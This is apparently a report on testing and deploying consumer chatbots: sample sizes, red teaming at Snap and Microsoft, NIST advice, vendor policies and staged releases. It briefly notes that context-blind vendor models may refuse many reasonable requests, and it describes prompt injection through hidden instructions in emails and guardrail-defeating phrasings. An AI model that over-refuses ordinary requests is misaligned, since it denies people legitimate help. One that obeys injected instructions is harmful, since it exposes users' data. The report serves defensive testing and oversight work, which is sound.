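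The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the team has not already used them to improve the product. Asking 20 questions 100 times each does not amount to 2,000 independent tests, because it leaves out every other question customers might ask. If developers adjust the system prompt until the assistant passes a fixed set of tests, a perfect score shows only that it passes those tests. The team can still use the old tests to notice when an update has broken something, but it needs new conversations to estimate the failure rate.

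Much larger test sets would help, but companies cannot test at anything like the scale of use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, whereas models in use answer billions a day. To get more information from each prompt, the researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured the probability p that it would produce a bad reply, rather than recording only whether it did. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted that line and extended it to the much larger number of prompts expected in use.

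The method uses 900 test prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000 prompts. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but a company that has seen no failures would still learn something from the forecast. Like the simpler calculation, the method has the weakness of assuming that the test prompts resemble those in real use. It is also expensive for a company that can't see the model's internal probabilities and has to estimate each one by sending the same prompt many times.

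### What red teaming finds that a sample misses

Red teamers choose the conversations that seem most likely to fail, so their results are a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will see a failure. In HackerOne's *Celebrating 10 Years of Partnership*, Ilana Arbisser of Snap describes red teaming as a way to learn "what's possible, not necessarily what's likely". If testers break an assistant in 30 of 100 attempts, that does not mean 30% of customer conversations go badly. Even if the assistant withstands all 100 attempts, customers may still meet a problem that no tester thought of, such as the login policy that Cursor's support bot invented.

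Red teaming can find some serious failures that are too rare to show up in a random sample of practical size. Suppose a phrasing that defeats the guardrails occurs in one of every ten million ordinary conversations. A random sample of 2,000 would have about a 0.02% chance of including it, while a persistent tester might find it in an afternoon. If someone then posted it online, thousands of people could copy it the next day. Some users also don't behave like typical customers, such as those who tried to get bargains from the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot.

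Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that standard test sets measure harms people have already defined, whereas a human red teamer can notice a new kind of harm and judge whether it matters in the particular product. Red teaming takes much more human effort than running a test set, and its results are harder to compare between products.

The Microsoft team also imitates ordinary users who mean no harm. The team thinks it is probably worse for a model to produce harmful content for an innocent user than to produce the same content for a hostile one, but most research concentrates on attackers. Moffatt and the Aesthetify customer were innocent users.

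### What Snap and Microsoft have published

HackerOne, a company that recruits outside security researchers for its clients, worked with Snap before Snap launched its first text-to-image product. Snap used several image models that already had guardrails, but wanted more testing because of the sensitivity around its users. Snap's safety team chose eight categories of harmful image, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders.

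HackerOne then ran the tests as a competition. Snap wrote detailed descriptions, called "flags", of images that would break its rules, and offered a payment for each flag. Twenty-one researchers from around the world tried to make the product generate these images. When several people submitted an image for the same flag, Snap paid for the most realistic one, with bonuses for other useful data. It removed each flag once someone had captured it, so that the researchers would move on to the next problem. HackerOne excluded people under 18, asked candidates how comfortable they were with disturbing material, and blurred the images until a researcher chose to see them.

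The first exercise had more than 100 flags. The second had ten, which Snap expected to be much harder and paid more for. Only four of the 21 researchers captured any, but this does not show that the guardrails had improved, because Snap had deliberately made the task harder. HackerOne does not report how many flags the researchers captured in the first exercise, what Snap repaired before launch, or whether the repairs kept working. HackerOne also sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to present the programme as a success.

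Even so, Snap's method had strengths. The descriptions were specific enough for two reviewers to agree on whether an image broke a rule, and Snap added the successful prompts to a permanent test set. Many of the most effective researchers knew little about AI and succeeded through persistence and unusual descriptions. This suggests that a smaller company could recruit useful testers without competing for machine learning experts.

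Snap (2024) reported that its work with HackerOne on image models had taken more than 2,500 hours by April 2024. That is about as much time as 62 of the supermarket's reviews, though Snap does not explain how it counted the hours or how many exercises they covered. Snap also introduced a check for AI Lenses, which alter or generate pictures. Its own team writes the prompts for these features, and reviewers remove risky ones early in development. This is much easier than testing a chatbot because Snap can read every prompt in advance.

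Snap's My AI chatbot went from idea to release in about eight weeks. Snap later held a private challenge to test the chatbot's answers about elections, with entries in seven EU languages, but HackerOne does not report the results. The published record of testing is therefore much better for Snap's images than for My AI, which is the subject of lawsuits by American states.

Microsoft is a far larger company with its own models, but its programme suggests how much work specialists consider necessary. Its AI red team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. That averages fewer than two a month, although the pace probably rose as Microsoft released more AI products. The supermarket's four reviewers were supposed to finish three reviews a week.

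The team first identifies a harm that a product could cause, then works out how someone might bring it about. To test an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating their gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty repetitions can reveal a strong tendency, but 50 clean results would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

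In other tests, the team held long conversations while posing as users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended self-harm. It was writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The team's job is to find risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a detailed account, but they do not report how often a finding delayed a launch, so readers cannot tell how much authority the team has.

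### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these exercises. It examined six public cases, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, how long it should last or what the organisers should publish. Members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported work lasting six to seven months. Testers with little time tended to return to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harms that were harder to produce could go untested.

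All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold the model. Only half published specific examples, and it was often unclear whether the developers had fixed the problems. The researchers conclude that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without explaining what it found. They argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

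The absence of a cancelled release is weaker evidence than it appears, because a company is much more likely to publish tests of a model it released than of one it abandoned, and a test that leads to a good repair has succeeded. The researchers also acknowledge that companies may do more in private. Their complaint about missing information is harder to answer. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews with practitioners, gives confidentiality as one reason researchers rarely get to observe industry testing.

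Feffer and colleagues think companies should continue red teaming. In every case they studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version is being tested, how much risk is acceptable, who will fix the problems and how to tell whether the fixes work. They also point out that choosing the team is difficult because insiders may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block one.

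Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism and accept that red teaming cannot guarantee safety. They argue that repeated testing and repair makes a system harder to attack, and that a common way of describing attacks would make findings easier to share. The first argument is reasonable for hostile users, who may give up if an attack takes too long. It is less convincing for innocent users, because a customer who gets a wrong answer about an allergy was not trying to attack the system.

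Feffer and colleagues later tested one part of the criticism, that the design of an exercise determines its results. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very general and very specific instructions produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm.

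These were simulations, so the same wording might affect human testers differently. But the main conclusion, that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", applies to Snap's competition. Its precise flags probably helped researchers concentrate, but nobody could be paid for finding a risk outside Snap's eight categories. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, examines who gets to define a problem. For a product that teenagers use, the company's safety team should probably not decide that alone.

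Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found that some risks to vulnerable users went unseen until after release. They interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, more than half of whom had under a year's experience of it. The participants worked in technology companies, universities, government projects and independent testing firms, so the findings may not apply to consumer companies elsewhere. But like the American interviews about review staff, the study found that resistance and inertia inside an organisation can weaken the work even when the testers have good methods.

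### What NIST advises

In the generative AI profile of its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards institute NIST warns that tests before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or unlike real use. It adds that good results in a few informal trials do not prove that a system is reliable.

NIST describes four kinds of red team. The first consists of members of the public, who bring their own experience and work best in large groups. The second consists of experts in a subject such as medicine or security. The third combines the two, and its experts might check and improve prompts that the public wrote. In the fourth, people work with an AI system, which may cost less and find different harms. NIST treats field testing, in which people use the product under realistic conditions, as a separate method. With enough users, a field test can estimate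 how likely a harm is, which red teaming cannot do.

Several of its recommendations answer problems in the earlier cases:

- People who run the tests should not be directly involved in developing the same model.
- The company should record the instructions it gives to red teamers.
- Those with authority to approve the release should receive the results.
- The company should document how public feedback, including red teaming, affected its decision to launch or not.
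- It should repeat adversarial tests regularly.
- It should reassess a vendor's model before using it for a purpose that the original tests did not cover.

If Snap had followed the third and fourth recommendations for My AI, it would have a dated record of what its decision-makers knew, and the dispute over the word "reckless" would be easier to settle. NIST leaves each company to decide, based on its tolerance for risk, how many tests are enough and how bad a result must be to stop a launch, so a company could follow the advice carefully and still accept too much risk.

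### Long conversations and assistants that act

Tests of single questions can miss failures that develop during a conversation. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 5% chance of containing a bad one. This assumes that the replies are independent, but the model receives its earlier replies with each new request and may build on a mistake. Testers therefore need to hold whole conversations, which is slow. Two thousand replies make only 40 conversations of that length, and even if all 40 are clean, the share of conversations that fail could still be as high as about 7%. This is a serious limitation for a toy that a child may talk to all afternoon.

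If an assistant can place orders, make payments or change an account, testers need to check its actions as well as its replies, because a reply may look correct when the action is wrong. Suppose a shopper asks a supermarket's assistant to remove almond flour from an order, and the assistant says it has done so but leaves the flour in. A tester who reads only the chat will pass this conversation. To catch the mistake, the company needs test accounts and dummy payment cards, and has to compare the order, the charge and the account before and after each test conversation.

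The testers should also interrupt the process, because if the payment system responds slowly, the assistant may try again and charge the customer twice. Testers need to check that the assistant asks before spending money, that it cannot act on another customer's account, and that the customer can cancel. Changing a delivery address at the last minute deserves more tests than adding milk to a basket because it is harder to reverse.

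Assistants that read material from strangers carry a further risk, because that material can contain hidden instructions for the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises emails, which could include a scammer's message. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its input. On that assumption, the company has to test what the rest of the system would allow if the model's output called for the worst possible action.

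This part of the work is closer to ordinary software testing. If the supermarket's code refuses any order above $200 without the customer's confirmation, testers can have the model request $201, $2,000 and a negative amount, and check that the code refuses each one. The code will respond to the same request in the same way each time, whatever the model writes in the chat.

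## What model vendors supply and what they leave to their customers, 2023 to 2026

Most of this testing falls to the supermarket, because model vendors seldom examine a customer's product before release. OpenAI used to do so. The changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026) shows that it had case-by-case requirements for applications by March 2021 and a process called "App Review" a year later. In October 2022 it let developers release an application without waiting for approval, provided they followed its policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and Snap released My AI within four months of the change.

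OpenAI had in effect reviewed and approved its customers' products before launch, but after 2022 customers had to do this themselves. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's policies have required customers to get its approval before using its models for national security or law enforcement, or offering services that give other people direct access to them. A company that only builds a model into its own app does not need approval under the direct-access rule.

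### The vendors' current rules

The rules of the three main vendors all took effect in 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) cover developers who connect to its Gemini models through its developer service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its Claude models, and took effect on 12 November according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), from the archive ConductAtlas.

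OpenAI and Anthropic both ban uses such as fraud, the promotion of self-harm and the sexualisation of children. A supermarket is unlikely to break these rules on purpose. Other rules affect an ordinary consumer product more directly:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 20 November 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Products that under-18s use | Allowed, with reasonable steps to keep content suitable | Forbidden if under-18s are likely to use them | Allowed, with extra safeguards |
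| Personal medical advice | Only with appropriate involvement of a licensed professional | Forbidden | Only after a qualified person has reviewed it |
| Safety filters | A free filter, which OpenAI recommends | Adjustable settings, which the customer chooses | Some built-in blocks, with extra free filters on request |

Google's age rule is the strictest, and it covers more than products made for children. It could apply to a supermarket's app, for example, because teenagers also order groceries. But these terms do not govern Google Cloud, the company's service for larger businesses, so the supermarket might face different conditions if it used Gemini there.

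Anthropic's rule on qualified review shows how hard it is to write one rule for every product. A qualified person must check any recommendation that diagnoses or treats a physical or mental health condition before it reaches the individual, but general education about nutrition or exercise needs no such check. If a chatbot like Tessa advised a daily calorie deficit, that might count as education for most users, but for a user with an eating disorder it might count as treatment or break Anthropic's separate ban on facilitating eating disorders. Anthropic cannot tell which case applies unless the deploying company tells it who is asking.

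The rules also complicate red teaming. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, yet *Safety best practices*, its guide for developers, recommends that customers red-team their own applications. The ban is probably aimed at outsiders, but the policy does not define "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic forbids users from tricking its models into producing harmful output without prior authorization, and Google forbids attempts to bypass its protections. A careful company would get written permission before its testers started, especially since a week of hostile prompts from one account may look like real abuse.

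### Tools, advice and enforcement

Vendors supply more safety tools than their customers have to use. OpenAI offers a free Moderation API that checks text for unsafe content. Its guide also recommends having a person review outputs where possible, requiring users to log in, limiting the length of their messages, and giving them a human-monitored way to report problems.

Some of OpenAI's advice would have helped in earlier cases. It notes that letting users choose from a vetted list can be safer than letting them type anything, and Pak'nSave's recipe bot needed that change. OpenAI also suggests sending a customer to the best existing help article instead of writing a new answer. If Cursor's support bot had done this, it could not have invented a login policy, although it might have sent people to an irrelevant page.

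Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* sorts its suggestions into levels. The basic level includes keeping an identifier for each request and suspending users who repeatedly break the rules. The intermediate level includes restricting users to a limited set of prompts. Only the last level, "comprehensive", includes human review of flagged prompts. In *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic warns that its safety features "are not failsafe" and describes committed customers as a second line of defence.

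OpenAI enforces some of its rules automatically. Its *Safety checks* describes how it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a company's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the company's access to the model. A company can attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can block that user instead of the whole company. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. A company that omits them risks losing its assistant for all customers because of one customer's repeated requests.

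The automatic blocking of individual users currently applies to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. This is a sensible priority for a vendor worried about weapons, but it would not catch a supermarket's ordinary failures, such as a wrong refund rule or an almond cake for a child with a nut allergy.

The vendors ask more of companies whose products serve children. In its *Under 18 API Guidance*, OpenAI requires reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate, which may include filters, monitoring and age checks. It reserves the right to audit customers and may suspend those that repeatedly fail to comply. It suspended an AI toy maker in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) lists similar safeguards in its guidelines for organisations serving minors. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which those organisations should then use.

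Anthropic says it will audit such organisations periodically. If one has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, and may suspend it if it refuses. Children may therefore have used a product for some time before anyone at Anthropic looks at it.

OpenAI also tells customers not to process the personal data of children under 13 unless they have first arranged for OpenAI to retain none of it. This protects the children's privacy, but presumably leaves OpenAI with little to examine if a parent complains. The deploying company therefore has to keep enough records to investigate complaints, and has to protect those records.

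### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the model's output is accurate and suitable. OpenAI promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, and otherwise supplies it "as is". The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over the customer's application.

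The agreement also limits what the two companies can recover from each other. With exceptions such as gross negligence, neither owes more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for the other's lost profits. A supermarket that had paid $60,000 could therefore recover at most $60,000 in most disputes, even if the failure cost it more. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so these terms may have changed.

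OpenAI gives its customers much better protection against copyright claims. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, it covers a customer's liability if a model's output infringes someone else's intellectual property. The customer can lose this protection by switching off, ignoring or not using the relevant filtering or safety features. OpenAI could similarly reward companies for testing a chatbot on children's questions, for example by accepting a share of the liability. That would be a much larger risk for OpenAI, because it is far easier to check whether a filter was on than whether a test was good.

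### Two studies of vendors' safety requirements in 2024

In *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (February 2024), the think tank Center for American Progress compared the protections in vendors' own chatbots with the safety requirements they set for outside developers, which it called "almost nonexistent". Vendors told developers to follow their usage policies and to disclose that a chatbot was AI, but the researchers found no clear mechanism for checking that they did. Even OpenAI's own store of customised chatbots had hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots within two days of opening, although OpenAI's policy banned them.

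Microsoft was a partial exception. It sold access to OpenAI's models with a content filter that customers had to use, and it was the only vendor whose code of conduct required any measures to reduce risk. The researchers thought Microsoft did not clearly explain how to meet those requirements.

Six months later, the think tank examined the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta for *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). It concluded that none had made the changes it had recommended. All six offered safety tools, but customers could generally leave them off. Only Microsoft reviewed and approved requests to weaken its monitoring in advance. The second study set out four priorities:

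- a way for users to report harmful output to the vendor as well as to the deploying company
- safety tools that vendors require and switch on by default
- regular figures on violations and on the action vendors take against them
- clear documentation to help customers follow the rules

Both studies relied on public documents, so they could not detect private contract terms or unpublicized enforcement. The second study's conclusion also concerns the full set of recommendations, and vendors had taken smaller steps. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June, had separate requirements for high-risk uses. But that year's public terms fit well with the researchers' main point that a company could build a consumer product without showing anyone that it had used the safety tools.

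Documentation has improved the most since then. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish specific advice on products for minors, and OpenAI explains the steps that lead it to cut off access. Vendors have also added checks to their own services, such as OpenAI's risk classification and Anthropic's real-time blocks, which work even if the customer installs nothing. Both companies claim a right to audit products for minors. Anthropic reports on its voluntary commitments in a public Transparency Hub, last updated in July (Anthropic, 2026).

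How users report problems has changed less. OpenAI still advises that users should "generally" have an easy way to report problems with an application, and the reports go to the company that deployed it. Anthropic provides an email address for complaints about its models' output. It also requires consumer chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, but doesn't require companies to say which model they use. A parent who gets a disturbing reply from a toy or a shopping app may therefore not know to write to Anthropic.

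Google has moved away from the think tank's advice on default settings. In the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), it told customers to lower the safety settings only if necessary and appropriate. In the 2026 version, it tells them they are responsible for choosing the necessary and appropriate settings. Both versions allow Google to review applications with less restrictive settings. The newer wording describes more accurately who decides, but Google no longer tells developers in a hurry to leave the settings alone.

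### Four ways in which the customer depends on its suppliers

A vendor cannot test its model with every customer's system prompt, data and audience, so its tests cover a different product from the one the customer releases. In its 2026 terms for models that control robots, Google states that it has not tested the models with all makes of hardware, that they may behave unpredictably, and that customers use them at their own risk. A company that makes a household robot therefore cannot treat Google's results as evidence about its own machine, which may be heavier or faster than any Google tested.

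The same gap exists for chatbots but is harder to see. In its *Child safety guidance for developers*, Anthropic tells customers that they are "best positioned" to deal with the risks of their own product because they control its design and know who uses it.

Companies still using GPT-5 have to meet OpenAI's December deadline whether or not their reviewers have time. OpenAI's services agreement also gives customers little protection against other changes. OpenAI may update its services periodically, and must email customers only if an update materially reduces what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, which takes a further 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) shows the five-day limit still in place in August.

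One of the supermarket's reviewers, who has 30 hours a week for reviews, could finish a 20-hour re-test in those five days but not a full 40-hour review. A model that became slightly ruder or more willing to discuss medicine might not trigger the notice, because it could still do everything it did before.

Staying on an old model has risks too. OpenAI advises companies that serve minors to use its newest flagship models, which have its latest protections. Considering the model alone, this is good advice, but each switch makes some of the customer's test results out of date. If the vendor releases three flagships a year and the supermarket re-tests all 40 of its existing features each time, at 20 hours per feature, the work takes 2,400 hours a year, or about 46 of the team's 120 hours each week. Re-testing once a year would take about 15 hours a week.

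Vendors use safeguards that their customers cannot inspect. OpenAI and Google both forbid customers from reverse engineering their services, and OpenAI now also bans attempts to extract a model's protected reasoning. Vendors have good reason for some secrecy, since a published list of what triggers a filter would help people avoid it. But the secrecy also affects honest customers. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress found users on OpenAI's help pages who could not tell why they had lost access.

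OpenAI has since explained more of the process, but its criteria can change, and it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If a shopper asked a supermarket's assistant innocent questions about mixing garden chemicals and OpenAI's system wrongly flagged them, the supermarket could see that the account had stopped working, but it could not see which message caused the block or reverse it. The 2025 agreement lets customers request independent audit reports once a year. These cover the security of OpenAI's systems, which matters for customers' data, but they reveal little about how the model will answer questions.

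Some organisations get a complete chatbot from a supplier, as NEDA did from Cass and the Chevrolet dealer did from Fullpath, and may never deal with the model vendor. The vendor's warnings and notices of change then go to the supplier, and the organisation learns of them only if the supplier passes them on.

The supplier may also store customers' conversations. Testing the chatbot's replies is no substitute for checking the supplier's security, because a weak password on its systems could expose those conversations however well the model answers. A dealership can ask for the model's name, an independent security audit, notice before any change and the right to switch the chatbot off. It probably has more influence before signing the contract than afterwards, though one dealer among the supplier's hundreds of customers may never have much.

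### Where safety belongs

One argument for building safety in at the vendor is that it employs specialists who know how its model fails, whereas a car dealer cannot hire a red team. The vendor can also fix a fault for every customer at once. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 companies each spent 40 hours finding and repairing the same weakness, they would spend 40,000 hours on work the vendor might do in a few hundred. The gap would be large on most assumptions. The vendor also sees misuse across many products, so it may recognise an attack that each customer has met only once.

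The Center for American Progress also argues that companies building a product concentrate on launching it, and that a company breaking the vendor's rules has no incentive to report itself. If safety tools are optional, the companies that most need them may be the least likely to install them. Snap had far more staff and money than most companies that deploy vendors' models, and it still missed an accepted "high" risk to children in four successive assessments.

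The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context, which the model often lacks. For example, a persuasive email may read the same whether the sender is advertising shoes or trying to steal passwords, so training cannot teach the model to refuse only the thief's request. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly lie outside the model, for example in the systems that scan incoming email.

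The argument also applies to honest users. A recipe for almond cake is dangerous only for someone with an allergy, and a reply about flirting is worse for a child than for an adult. A vendor that tried to prevent every such harm without knowing the context would have to refuse many reasonable requests, such as a supermarket customer's question about carving knives. The deploying company can know the user's age, the product and the purpose of the conversation, and can design the feature so that some questions never reach the model.

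OpenAI and Anthropic take a similar view when they tell customers to add their own safeguards. The advice may be sound, though it also suits vendors by leaving much of the work and most of the liability with somebody else. However, a company may have the necessary context and still lack the staff or expertise to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the model cannot do the whole job, but their email example relies on specialised security systems, and a small retailer has nothing comparable for checking what its chatbot tells children.

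Vendors and consumer companies could reasonably divide safety work according to the information each has. Instructions for self-harm are dangerous in almost any consumer product, so the vendor should block them for everyone, with no option to turn the block off. Allergens, refund rules and doctors' titles depend on facts that the consumer company holds, so that company has to test what the feature says about them. Both have to deal with age, because the consumer company has to find out how old the user is and pass that on to the model, and the vendor has to make the model respond to it reliably.

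Vendors could also do more to make sure customers do their share of the safety work. Reviewing every application, as OpenAI did before November 2022, would be slow and expensive with today's customer numbers. Microsoft had far fewer reviews to do under its 2024 rule because customers needed approval only to weaken the standard monitoring. A vendor could review products for children in the same selective way, asking for a named person responsible for safety, a description of the users and a set of test results before allowing access. Some companies would submit poor tests or copy somebody else's, but the vendor would at least have a document to compare with the product when complaints arrived.

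## Releasing first, withdrawing and waiting: large consumer brands, 2024 to 2026

Vendors seldom inspect a product before launch, so the deploying company largely decides when its feature is ready. It can keep testing, or release the feature to a few customers and correct it as they use it. Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, favours the second approach for AI that takes spoken orders. In the Orange County Business Journal article *Taco Bell’s AI Adventure*, he described it as "something to start early and iterate often".

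### What early release needs in order to work

The argument for releasing early is that testing can't find every failure. Customers bring questions, accents and habits that no test team would think of, and even a respectable test set of 2,000 conversations equals only about three minutes of use for a product that handles a million a day. If only a small group has the feature, a failure should reach few people before the company fixes it.

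How few depends on monitoring and speed as well as on the size of the group. Suppose an assistant gives a bad answer in one of every 2,000 conversations, and one in ten of the customers affected complains. On average, ten customers will have had a bad answer by the time the first complaint arrives, however large the group is. (If a share r of them complain, the average is 1/r.) The size of the group matters afterwards, while the company works out what is wrong and switches the feature off:

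| Conversations a day | Bad answers up to the first complaint | Further bad answers if the company takes an hour | If it takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 21 | 3,500 |

On these invented numbers, a company that releases a feature to all its customers but can switch it off within an hour gives fewer bad answers (31) than one that releases it to 1% of its customers and takes a week to switch it off (45). A product team should therefore probably test the off switch, and find out who reads complaints at weekends, before it debates how large the first group should be.

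The method works badly when customers can't recognise a bad answer. If only one in 1,000 people who get a bad answer complains, about 1,000 will have had one before the company hears of it. The method also works badly when the harm is permanent. A company can tolerate ten wrong drinks to find a fault, but not ten almond cakes for children with nut allergies, so it has to look for failures that could cause permanent harm before any customer has the feature.

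The first users to get a feature should resemble later customers without being more vulnerable, which rules out a group with as many teenagers as Snap's. Employees are a safer choice, though adults trying out their employer's chatbot may not ask what a 14-year-old would. Early users also take on risk for everyone else's benefit, often without knowing it. A clear notice and an easy way to reach a person would address much of this concern.

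### Drive-through ordering

Drive-throughs suit early release well because a chain can start with one restaurant, an employee can listen in and take over, and the customer usually discovers a wrong order within minutes. Wendy's tested its AI order-taker, which uses a Google Cloud language model, in Columbus, Ohio, and had extended it to 36 restaurants in Ohio and Florida by October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Wendy's operates all 36 itself, so it can presumably stop the system without negotiating with franchise owners. Service in the Columbus test was 22 seconds faster than the regional average, but that figure does not measure how often orders were correct.

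Accuracy figures also depend on what is counted. Popeyes reported 97% accuracy in a British pilot, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. If that means 97% of orders, a restaurant that takes 300 orders a day would get nine wrong. If it means 97% of items, only about 86% of five-item orders would be entirely right, and about 42 of 300 such orders would contain a mistake. People taking orders make mistakes too, so a chain needs to know their error rate to judge the AI system.

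McDonald's began its trial of AI drive-through ordering with IBM in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, so the system may not have used a generative model. The trial reached more than 100 restaurants. Customers were posting videos of misunderstood orders by 2023, and CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders* mentions reports that the system sometimes got even simple orders wrong. McDonald's announced the end of the trial in June 2024 and, according to Silicon UK's *McDonald’s Ends Its AI Drive-Through Assistant Experiment*, told franchise owners that it would shut the system down on 26 July, at least six months after the first videos.

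McDonald's gave no public reason for ending the trial. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), its US restaurant chief, Mason Smoot, mentioned "successes to date" and a wish to explore voice ordering "more broadly". The complaints suggest that quality was at least part of the reason. The trial worked reasonably well as a staged release. The withdrawal was slow, but most of the mistakes did little harm, and the company had not put the system into its other restaurants.

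Taco Bell received similar complaints about its voice AI but kept using it. The system was in more than 100 restaurants in 13 states by July 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported plans to expand it to hundreds. By August 2025 it was in more than 500, customers were complaining of errors and delays, and some were placing prank orders. *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* (Ha, 2025) describes a customer who asked for 18,000 cups of water to "bypass" the AI and reach a human.

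A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected any order for more than, say, 50 of one item. The customer's motive suggests that asking for a person had not worked, or that the customer did not expect it to. A test team that measured only whether the system understood orders would miss this problem.

Mathews admitted to mixed experiences with the system and said the company was having an "active conversation" about when to use it. Briefly's *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through* quotes a plan to coach restaurants on when to use the AI and when to monitor it and "jump in as necessary". Taco Bell thus kept the system but changed how people supervised it.

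In July 2026 Taco Bell announced a larger agreement with Omilia, its voice AI supplier since 2023. Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus* reports that the system is in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, about a tenth of the chain, so the expansion has been fairly slow. Omilia says that orders take no longer than with a human and that restaurants using the system keep their staff longer. Neither claim addresses the complaints about errors, and the restaurants that adopted the system may already have differed from the others.

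Wrong orders are usually easy to fix, but allergies are the main exception. If a customer asks for a burger without cheese because of a milk allergy and the system drops the request, the customer may not notice until after taking a bite. A chain could reduce this risk by passing any order that mentions an allergy to an employee, however well the AI performs on average.

### Apple's summaries of the news

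In late 2024 Apple offered iPhone owners a feature that condensed several notifications into one short message. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that it ran on the phone using a small Apple model, so no outside vendor was involved. The feature was optional and worked only on the latest iPhones, which limited its reach. Still, a very large number of people buy new iPhones, and buying one is a poor criterion for selecting a test group.

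The summaries soon included false news. One, which appeared under the BBC's name, told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Another reduced a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC complained to Apple in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. (The BBC was reporting on its own complaint, but the article quotes Apple's statements.) After further criticism, Apple announced it would disable summaries for news and entertainment apps.

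Willison wrote about the Mangione error on 14 December, and MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported the removal on 16 January. Apple therefore took at least 33 days to remove the feature, compared with less than one for the eating disorder charity NEDA, which had a tiny fraction of Apple's staff. The change came first in a beta, a trial version of the phone's software. Users without the beta had to wait for the finished version and install it, so the summaries presumably continued on many phones after Apple had decided to stop them.

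Two of the conditions for early release were missing here. Readers who saw a false headline under the BBC's name had no reason to doubt it, so few would have complained. If the summaries stayed on the phone, as Willison's account implies, Apple could not easily have read them either, which would have protected privacy but made monitoring harder. Apple also could not take back a false headline once someone had read it. The BBC's reputation suffered too, although the BBC had not chosen to take part.

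Apple could have found this failure before release by running the feature on several thousand old news alerts and having people compare the results with the original headlines. It may have run such a test and judged the error rate acceptable, but it has not published one.

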